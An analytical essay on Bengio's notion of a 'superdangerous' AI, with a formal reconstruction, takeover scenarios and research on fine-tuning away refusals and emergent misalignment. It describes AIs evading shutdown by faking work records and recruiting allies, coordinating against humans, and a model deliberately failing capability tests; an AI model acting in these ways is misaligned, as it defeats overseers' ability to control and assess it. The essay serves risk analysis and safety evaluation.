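The multiplication shouldn't be taken too literally, because intent has no unit and doubling it means nothing definite. The useful part of the formula is that both factors are necessary. The formula also treats the factors as independent. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, describes one tradition of models that tracks the growth of military capability and a newer one that tracks how friendly or hostile nations are, and he studies the effects of the two together. For AI, independence would mean that a system's goals can change while its abilities stay the same, which Bengio's definition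 assumes.

### A formal reading

Bengio did not give a formula. The following is a reconstruction of his definition.

Let S be an AI system and E the world in which it operates, including society's defences, the other AI systems in use and the access that people have given S. Let G be the set of goals whose execution could be catastrophic. The danger of S in E is then:

D(S, E) = the maximum, over all goals g in G, of P(S causes a catastrophe in E, if S pursues g)

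S is superdangerous in E if it is superhuman and D(S, E) is greater than some threshold θ. The threshold stands for Bengio's word "significant", which he did not quantify. The probability D(S, E) also needs a time limit, such as ten years. It covers only catastrophes that S causes. Otherwise it would be positive even for a pocket calculator, because a nuclear war might break out anyway.

Suppose θ is 2% and that S, a superhuman system, could pursue any of three catastrophic goals. All the numbers here are invented.

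| | Today's defences | After power companies secure their grids | After laboratories also screen orders for dangerous DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: black out a continent for months | 8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Goal: release an engineered virus | 3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Goal: seize power by manipulating officials | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| D(S, E), the highest of the three | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Superdangerous? | Yes | Yes | No |

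S has the same abilities in every column, but better defences make it stop being superdangerous, and neglecting them could make it superdangerous again. Securing the grids cuts the largest probability to a sixteenth of what it was, but the danger falls only to 3%, because the virus is still possible.

Averaging the three probabilities would be misleading. The average falls from 4% to 1.5% when the companies secure their grids, which is below the threshold, so S would seem safe even though it still had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe with a virus. The average also depends on how many goals someone lists. Adding a hundred catastrophic goals that S has almost no chance of achieving would make S look nearly harmless.

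The maximum depends on reading Bengio's condition as "if it had some such goal". Bengio must have meant this, since one way of causing a catastrophe is enough. If the condition meant "whichever such goal it had", S would have to be a threat with every goal in G. A brilliant hacker that knew no biology would then not be superdangerous, because it would fail at making a virus.

E seems to belong in the definition because whether something threatens humanity depends partly on how well we can protect ourselves. Some readers may object that an AI surrounded by good defences could still be superdangerous, just as a wine glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even though it would survive a fall. But some dispositions do depend on a thing's surroundings. A key loses its power to open a certain door when somebody changes the lock, although the key itself is unchanged. Being a threat to humanity seems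 more like the key's power than the glass's fragility.

Bengio's own poll supports this reading. One of its four statements is that people will be able to protect themselves with existing defensive measures if somebody gives a superhuman AI a catastrophic goal, or makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The probability that this statement is false is close to D. The main difference is that the poll concerns the goals people would actually give such systems, while D assumes the worst goal.

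He also expects a large and diverse set of safe, comparably intelligent AIs to help against a rogue one. If so, the first system of a given strength could be superdangerous while an equally strong system released two years later is not. In the FAQ, he therefore worries most about a sudden algorithmic improvement that takes one system far beyond all the others.

### What the supposition holds fixed

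To find out what difference a goal would make, we have to change only the goal. The system's abilities stay the same, but it is less clear whether its affordances, the actions open to it, should too.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed. The paper describes such a person as having zero affordances, so that even great intelligence would not let them act on the world. A superhuman AI on a computer with no outside connection might seem to be in the same position. Even if it had a catastrophic goal, it apparently couldn't act on that goal while its access stayed fixed.

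But it can still talk to its operators. Bengio and colleagues count this as an affordance, because a system that can influence people can act through them. They also warn against thinking that a system limited to internet access is severely restricted, because human hackers achieve a lot online and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

It therefore seems best to start with the access S has and let the probability cover any further access it might gain by its own efforts, such as persuading an operator to connect it. If a company connects S to the internet for ordinary business reasons, that changes E, and D needs a new estimate. A model can become superdangerous without being retrained, for example when someone gives it an email account and a payment card.

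This approach also keeps the definition from being too broad. If the supposition could include unlimited access, a system that was merely good at planning would count as superdangerous, and so would many people, because they would be threats if they commanded an army.

### From answering questions to acting

Bengio's oracle only answers questions and has no goals, so it may seem odd to ask what would happen if it had catastrophic ones. Bengio and colleagues describe how a wrapper would turn it into an agent. If the small firm with the unpaid invoices had such a system, the procedure would be roughly this:

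1. The bookkeeper types a goal into an ordinary program: collect the unpaid invoices.
2. The program asks the AI system what an agent with this goal would do next, given everything that has happened so far.
3. The system answers that the agent would email a certain customer.
4. The program sends the email.
5. The program adds the customer's reply to its record and goes back to step 2.

No part of this arrangement is much of an agent on its own, but together the parts pursue the money. The question-answering system supplies the intelligence, a line of text sets the goal, and the program's email account provides the affordances. Someone could replace that goal with a worse one in a few seconds.

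Under a strict reading, the question-answering system is not superdangerous before anyone builds the loop, because it has never had a goal and can't even send an email. But the loop is short and contains no special knowledge, so nearly all of the combined system's power comes from the question-answering system. It seems reasonable to call the question-answering system superdangerous if the combined system would be.

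This reasoning needs a limit. An empty laptop would also be a threat if somebody installed a sufficiently powerful AI on it, but nobody would call the laptop superdangerous. The installed AI would supply the intelligence, whereas the loop supplies only a goal and some access. Whatever we add to imagine a system with goals should be easy to build and should not supply the intelligence.

The 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI, a question-answering AI that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Its designers acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent, perhaps by accident. Their main technical safeguard is to have the system estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and withhold the answer if that probability is too high. In the reconstruction, this lowers D only if the person who wants the agent can't remove the safeguard.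 Bengio and colleagues say that laws and international treaties will be necessary as well as technical measures.

### Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three properties to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe: affordances (the actions available to it), intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes in the world over others). Each property is a matter of degree.

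A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but one that artificially doubles the weight of one answer has a preference. A language model trained only to predict human writing is not goal-directed either. It usually becomes goal-directed through later training, in which people reward some answers over others. Even without that training, a loop like the bookkeeper's can use the model in a goal-directed way.

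Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of the three properties would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. This is slightly weaker than what follows if all three are necessary, since removing any one should then be enough. Their Scientist AI would have no goal-directedness and very few affordances. They restrict both properties because agency comes in degrees and a safeguard might fail. A narrow AI, such as one that drives a car, is restricted in intelligence instead. They think some narrow agents could be operated safely, although several of them might collude.

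The definition of "superdangerous" explicitly covers two of the properties, intelligence (through the word "superhuman") and goal-directedness (through the supposition about goals). It doesn't mention affordances, so it gives no clear answer about an AI on an isolated computer. The reconstruction fills this gap by including the system's access in E.

The argument about three properties applies to loss of control but not to misuse, because a system without any goals can still contribute to a catastrophe that somebody intends. If someone asks a question-answering system to design a biological weapon and then builds it, the person supplies the goal and takes the actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as a way of misusing Scientist AI. We could think of the person as a slow version of the loop, asking what to do next, doing it and reporting back.

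### A Go program and a harmless polymath

A Go program that beats every human player is too narrow to be superhuman in Bengio's sense, and it would not be a threat either. It takes in a board position and returns a move, so it can't be given a goal like blacking out the power grid. Retraining it to lose as fast as possible would change only how it plays Go. Building a loop around it wouldn't make it dangerous, because Go moves can't serve as advice about power stations.

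Suppose a system outperforms every expert at five thousand harmless tasks, such as identifying birdsong, dating pottery and grading diamonds. It is surely superhuman, since five thousand different tasks are a vast array. But if it has no other skills, it could do nothing to destroy humanity even if that were its goal. A system can therefore be superhuman without being superdangerous.

Probably no one will build such a system, except by combining five thousand specialised programs. A single model that learned all these tasks would probably have done so by becoming good at reading, reasoning and learning, and those abilities also apply to harmful subjects. Skills that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. For example, a fraudster could combine the abilities to write a polite letter in any of 200 languages, imitate a person's style and remember what somebody likes.

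### Very many copies of a human-level system

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that some AI systems might be a serious threat even if none of them is better than a capable person at anything. His conclusion is conditional in the same way as Bengio's definition. He asks what would happen if AIs were aimed at defeating humanity, "for whatever reason", and leaves the question of why they might be for later posts. By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

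The argument depends on how much cheaper it is to run an AI than to train it. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company trains the first system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Once training is over, the company's computers are free to run copies:

Number of copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation that one copy uses in a year

Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year. With as much computation as training took, the company could run about 320 million copies for a year. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the company could run about 32 million.

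Karnofsky himself estimates several hundred million copies, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He points out that this is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, buy or rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, which might bring their number to billions. He compares the situation to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

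Two later estimates help show how realistic these numbers are. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. If a person thinks at about 380 words per minute for eight hours, they use 240,000 tokens, which implies about 80 million workers. Counting instead the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people an hour gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000.

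These workers cover only tasks that AI can already do, so they aren't the complete remote workers Karnofsky has in mind. The spread of results also shows how uncertain any such headcount is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes something closer to Karnofsky's idea. He expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million instances could then do as much work as 10 to 100 million people, although he says the physical world might slow them down.

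Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the computers, but he thinks the AIs could probably get around this. They might recruit human allies to rent servers and property for them, or fake their work records so that a company's machines seemed busy with ordinary business. With a few places safe from shutdown, they could go on making money and developing weapons. He also argues that it wouldn't help for many companies and governments to have AIs of their own if the AIs all coordinated against humans.

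That last answer depends on a very strong supposition, that rival companies' models share a goal and would work together. Supposing that all copies of one model share a goal is a much smaller step, since they come from the same training. If we suppose catastrophic goals only for one company's copies, the other AIs remain part of the defences in E, and D may be a good deal lower.

The growth from hundreds of millions to billions is also less certain than the starting number, because each new copy needs chips and electricity, which would at first come from factories and power stations run by people. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response by a self-described non-specialist, expresses doubt that an economy could absorb hundreds of millions of new workers within about a year, or that they would be useful outside certain sectors. The response still treats Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible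 and as not dependent on such large numbers.

Karnofsky makes a strong case that AIs could threaten civilisation without any individual AI being better than a skilled person, because their numbers, speed and coordination could be enough. He calls his account of how they might avoid shutdown speculative, and it doesn't establish that they would win.

### Does "superhuman" belong in the definition?

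Whether Karnofsky's AIs are superdangerous depends on what we count as the system. A single copy is not superhuman, but if the copies work together well enough to count as one system, that system might be, just as Boeing can do things that no engineer can.

| Case | Superhuman? | A threat if it had a catastrophic goal? | Superdangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go program | No | No | No |
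| System superhuman at 5,000 harmless tasks | Yes | No | No |
| One copy of a human-level system | No | Probably not | No |
| Hundreds of millions of coordinated copies | Only if they count as one system | Yes, if Karnofsky is right | Only if they count as one system |
| Simple program that controls nuclear missiles | No | Yes | No |

Under this definition, whether AI is superdangerous depends on how we count systems. This is awkward, because hundreds of millions of coordinated copies would be equally threatening whether we called them one system or many. The definition is also vague because it relies on the word "superhuman". We can't tell whether a system is superdangerous without knowing whether it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, even when the threat is clear.

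Bengio gives another reason to doubt that the word is necessary. He points out in the FAQ that even a virus, which has virtually no intelligence, could destroy humanity.

Without the word "superhuman", however, the definition would cover the last case in the table. A few lines of code with control of a country's nuclear missiles would be a grave threat if their goal were to launch, but almost all of the danger would come from the missiles and the people who connected the code to them. Bengio's definition is meant to cover only systems that are dangerous because of what they can do, and requiring them to be superhuman is a rough way of ensuring this.

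A more precise way would be to compare S with a very simple program, S₀, that has the same access and runs in the same number of copies:

Danger due to ability = D(S, E) − D(S₀, E)

For the missile program, the difference is about zero, because any other simple program would be just as dangerous in its place. For Karnofsky's population, it could be large, since hundreds of millions of copies of a simple script would achieve very little. The Go program and the harmless polymath still score close to zero. This test doesn't require counting tasks or deciding which humans to compare the system with.

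Its main drawback is that it would also count a specialised system that was extremely good at, say, attacking computer networks. Bengio may not have wanted that, because he says in the FAQ that specialised systems are "much safer by nature" and that people are unlikely to lose control of them. But his remark about generality suggests the opposite. It seems best to keep "superdangerous" for systems that are also superhuman, as Bengio defined it. The word "superhuman" narrows the set of systems under discussion, but being superhuman isn't what makes any of them a threat.

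### How bad is "catastrophic"?

The formal reading has two thresholds, the probability θ at which a threat becomes significant and the amount of harm that makes an outcome catastrophic. Bengio did not specify either, though he counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, along with mass death.

Political damage of this kind need not kill anyone. An AI could end democracy in a country with very little bloodshed by helping the government read every message, predict every protest and arrest the organisers in advance. It is less clear how widespread the damage must be to meet the definition. Because the definition requires a threat to humanity, the loss of democracy in one small country is probably not enough, but its loss in most of the world's democracies surely would be.

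*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses definitions fairly typical of academic work. A catastrophic risk is one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might too. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones.

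Two American state laws set a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law covers the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

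The text from the New York State Legislature limits the kinds of incident that count. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

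The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful federal government activity. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as lost property.

The figure of 50 is partly a matter of choice. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed, used the same $1 billion figure but set the number of people at more than 100.

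OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and releasing models with dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for harm between those of the state laws and the academic definitions. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Source | People harmed | Money | Political harm |
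|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Not included |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not included |
| Chin: catastrophic risk | For example, several million deaths | Not specified | Severe disruption of the global order |
| Chin: existential risk | Not specified | Not specified | Included if it destroys humanity's long-term potential |
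| Bengio: catastrophic outcomes | A large fraction of humans dead | Not specified | Severe damage to human rights and democracy |

Several million deaths is tens of thousands of times the legal figure of 50. Much of the gap exists because the definitions serve different purposes. The state laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. If the threshold is too low, a company has to do some extra paperwork, so a low threshold makes sense. It would make less sense to call a system a threat to humanity because it could cause one explosion at a chemical plant.

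The laws are also narrower than Bengio's idea in some ways. An AI that rigged elections in twenty countries without hurting anyone or destroying property would not meet their definition of catastrophic risk, though it plainly fits Bengio's meaning of the word. The words "single incident" may also exclude harm that builds up gradually, such as a million small frauds or the slow replacement of honest news with propaganda.

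Like "superdangerous", the legal definition covers what a model could do, not only what it has done. New York requires large developers to explain how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But the law counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, so someone must think the harm could really happen, not merely imagine a goal that would lead to it.

The two thresholds should also depend on each other. Bengio and colleagues note that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. A system with a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people has an expected toll of six deaths. A system with a 1% chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of about 80 million, not counting the loss of all future generations. If θ were 2% for every kind of catastrophe, the first system would count as dangerous and the second as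 acceptable, so θ has to be much lower for extinction than for harms that a country could recover from.

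## Can harmful goals be supposed while ability stays the same?

To test whether an AI system is superdangerous, we imagine that it has catastrophic goals and the same abilities it has now. This would be a poor test if changing the goals also removed the abilities. If petrol turned into water whenever a flame came near it, calling it flammable would be misleading, because nobody could burn it. Some philosophers suspect that intelligence and decent values are connected in a similar way, so that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to reject that goal.

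Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a system with great ability and terrible goals could exist. Experiments on language models address the more practical question of whether someone could change how an actual system behaves without damaging its abilities.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the best-known argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. His orthogonality thesis is that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

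Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an aim. This makes the thesis fairly plausible, since the same skill can be used to plan a hospital or a bank robbery. He accepts that rationality may require more than this skill, and uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning, for instance at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

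Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do little to rule out a dangerous system, because a catastrophic goal can be simple and a system usually needs its intelligence to achieve one.

The thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people move from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. The complaint is fair, but Bengio's definition doesn't depend on hostile AI being likely. It does need slightly more than Bostrom's thesis because it is about a particular system, and a murderous superintelligence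 might be possible in principle even if nobody could turn any existing system into one.

### Bengio's answer to the objection

In Question 10 of the FAQ, the sceptic suggests that a system's intelligence and goals might be inseparable, so that nobody could give it a goal that contradicted its basic instructions not to harm humans.

Bengio grants that people can't easily drop some of their goals, such as compassion. But a minority of people do ignore compassion, and nearly everyone is good at taking on new goals at work. AI researchers also routinely change the goals of learning machines, which is how a machine can have winning at Go as its only goal.

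The Go example is weaker than it looks, because a program that is rewarded for something new and trained again learns new skills along with the new goal. This shows that the training method works for many goals, but not that a finished system keeps its abilities when its goal changes. The example of people at work fits better, since an accountant who moves from a charity to a casino can still do accounts. But the accountant's deeper aims, such as supporting a family, may not have changed.

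Bengio also points out that a person could give a system an aim such as military victory, in which avoiding harm to humans is not the overriding concern. This wouldn't require removing the system's good goals, because a system that gives some weight to people's welfare might still do terrible harm if it gives more weight to something else. He cites Stuart Russell's example of gorillas, which humans are driving towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit.

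### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically be built, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

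Müller and Cannon accept both premises if "intelligence" is read in the right sense in each. The first needs general intelligence, meaning human intelligence but more of it. The second needs instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal the system has. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon don't think that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would fix the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on and change their goals, and a system with far greater general intelligence should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. A chess program is extremely good at achieving its goal, but it threatens nobody because its calculations cover only the board.

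To become dangerous, the chess program would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would not also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, yet could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

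### Replies to the objection

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider any thought that a human can without accepting it or acting on it. If somebody tells the program that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, it can agree and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the Commandments.

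Häggström also explains why such a system would seldom change its final goal. Suppose a system whose final goal is to make paperclips evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so the system would keep its original goal.

In exceptional cases, an AI can serve its goal by abandoning it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The paperclip maker accepts, because this is how to get the most paperclips. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a rationale, because thinking about bank robbery can serve the goal of winning at Go, while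 abandoning that goal rarely does.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. He also considers a more empirical objection from the philosopher Peter Railton. Based partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Railton suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. If he is right, highly intelligent systems might usually be capable of moral thinking, though they would not have to be.

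Dung thinks critics would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities require certain final goals. Current AI gives some evidence that they don't. Programs trained on video games sometimes learn to collect points by circling endlessly, which takes skill but achieves nothing anyone wanted. Dung leaves open whether training could produce broad real-world ability with an equally wide range of goals.

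Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, might still support the objection. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. After considering several objections, it gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone isn't enough to rule out harmful goals in intelligent agents. The agents would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to make the agents act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that if they do, most of his reasoning fails. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable final goal.

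According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards moral realism. About 41% accept or lean towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it. Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't protect anyone, because it only affects what counts as a sincere judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everybody, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

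### Does either premise fail?

The reason Müller and Cannon give doesn't refute either premise. They show that a dangerous system must be able to look beyond its immediate task, and they probably also show that it could think about its goals. But they don't show that a system able to think about a goal is likely to give it up. People do give up goals after reflection, which offers some support for that step, but people may not have fixed final goals to begin with.

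This last point also weakens Häggström's reply. His paperclip maker has one definite final goal and judges everything by it. A language model trained on human writing may have a jumble of tendencies, more like a person's, and it could conceivably reason its way out of a harmful aim. So whether a real system would keep a bad goal long enough to do harm is partly an empirical question.

The objection has less force against "superdangerous" than against Bostrom's "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, so a superintelligence has to be very good at ethics. Bengio's superhuman system has to be better than people at a vast array of tasks, which needn't include moral reasoning. Müller and Cannon accept nearly all that Bengio's definition requires, since they grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic,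 damage if people design or use it badly.

### Training a model towards its worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights (its numerical settings) and train it further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it, and they reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

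Their further training aimed to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its abilities on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so these abilities evidently did not depend on its refusals.

The released model scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the altered model scored higher than they did. Someone who saw only the released model's score might have concluded that it had no knowledge of the subject.

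The rest of the results were less alarming. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

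The study fits Bengio's supposition only approximately, because its biology training added some ability as well as willingness. This made sense for OpenAI, because an attacker who downloads a model can also teach it new things. But "superdangerous" describes a system with the abilities it has now, so a system that would be a threat only after millions of dollars of extra training is more like a component of a superdangerous system.

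Wallace and colleagues made the model willing to help with other people's goals, but did not give it a catastrophic goal of its own. That willingness is enough to test for misuse, and for a system that somebody puts in a loop with a harmful instruction. Such a test is weaker evidence about a system that would pursue a harmful goal by itself over months, against resistance.

### Emergent misalignment

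Other researchers have made models behave badly almost by accident. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and calls for the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

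An incompetent model can also give dreadful advice, so it is important to check whether a model's behaviour has worsened or only its ability. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, producing 104 altered models. They tested each one on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and left out items from the subject the model was trained on.

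For each kind of behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible deterioration had happened:

Shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If 20% of a model's answers were bad before training and 60% were bad afterwards, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. The capability tests covered science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The table gives each model's averages over the 13 datasets.

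| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
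| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. Two of those six, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, hardly became misaligned on average, so they are weak evidence about whether ability survives. The other four are better evidence because their behaviour became clearly worse while their test scores barely moved. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the models hardly shifted, so the bad answers seem to have been responsible.

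Ministral-3-14B is harder to interpret because it had both the largest shift and the largest loss of capability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

Qwen3-8B's coherence, the share of its answers that made sense, fell by 26.5 points, although its capability score rose slightly. A system that occasionally produces nonsense can still pass an exam, but it may struggle to carry out a long plan. If each step has a one in ten chance of making no sense, a plan that needs 20 sensible steps in a row succeeds only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do better.

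These figures come from a single training run for each combination of model and dataset, and other AI models judged the behaviour. The capability tests are far easier than any task that would threaten humanity. The results suggest that a model can keep its ordinary competence through a large change in behaviour, which is some evidence against a very tight connection between intelligence and good conduct. They don't show that the altered models had acquired a lasting goal, since a model that recommends wiping out humanity in one answer may have no plan to do so.

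Emergent misalignment suggests that tendencies are connected, even if they are not closely connected with ability. Most of the models trained on a narrow task also behaved worse on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong examples. They could also partly predict which questions would get bad answers after the narrow training from the model's internal activity before it, so the original model seems to influence the form that the misbehaviour takes.

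Bostrom's picture of axes along which agents can freely vary is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people train a real model, because changing one tendency may change several others. This makes it harder to give a system exactly the goals one wants, but a capable system can still have harmful goals.

### Capability, propensity and arguments from inability

Developers can't test a model with every catastrophic goal and observe the result, but they can measure its capability separately from its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. A refusal rate measures propensity. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what it could do once someone removed the refusals.

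Capability tests therefore use, where possible, a version of the model that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with such a "helpful-only" version of o3 in biology. This approximates Bengio's supposition in practice, since the tester supplies the harmful goal and the model supplies the ability.

If even the willing version can't do what a catastrophe would require, the developer can argue from inability, which means claiming that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out this kind of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper about how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe. It usually has these steps:

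1. Identify the abilities that a system would need in order to cause a catastrophe.
2. Choose tasks that any system with those abilities should be able to do.
3. Make the model willing, give it suitable tools and help it do its best.
4. If it still fails by a comfortable margin, conclude that it lacks the necessary abilities.

OpenAI used an argument of this kind for gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

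This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system can learn a goal that makes it behave as intended in training and safety tests, but not after release. A propensity test could miss such a goal, but the goal matters much less if the system lacks the abilities needed to act on it.

### Why failing a test is weak evidence of inability

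If a model passes a fair test, it must have had the ability. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool, run out of time or given up. It might even have failed on purpose, for example because it had learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions.

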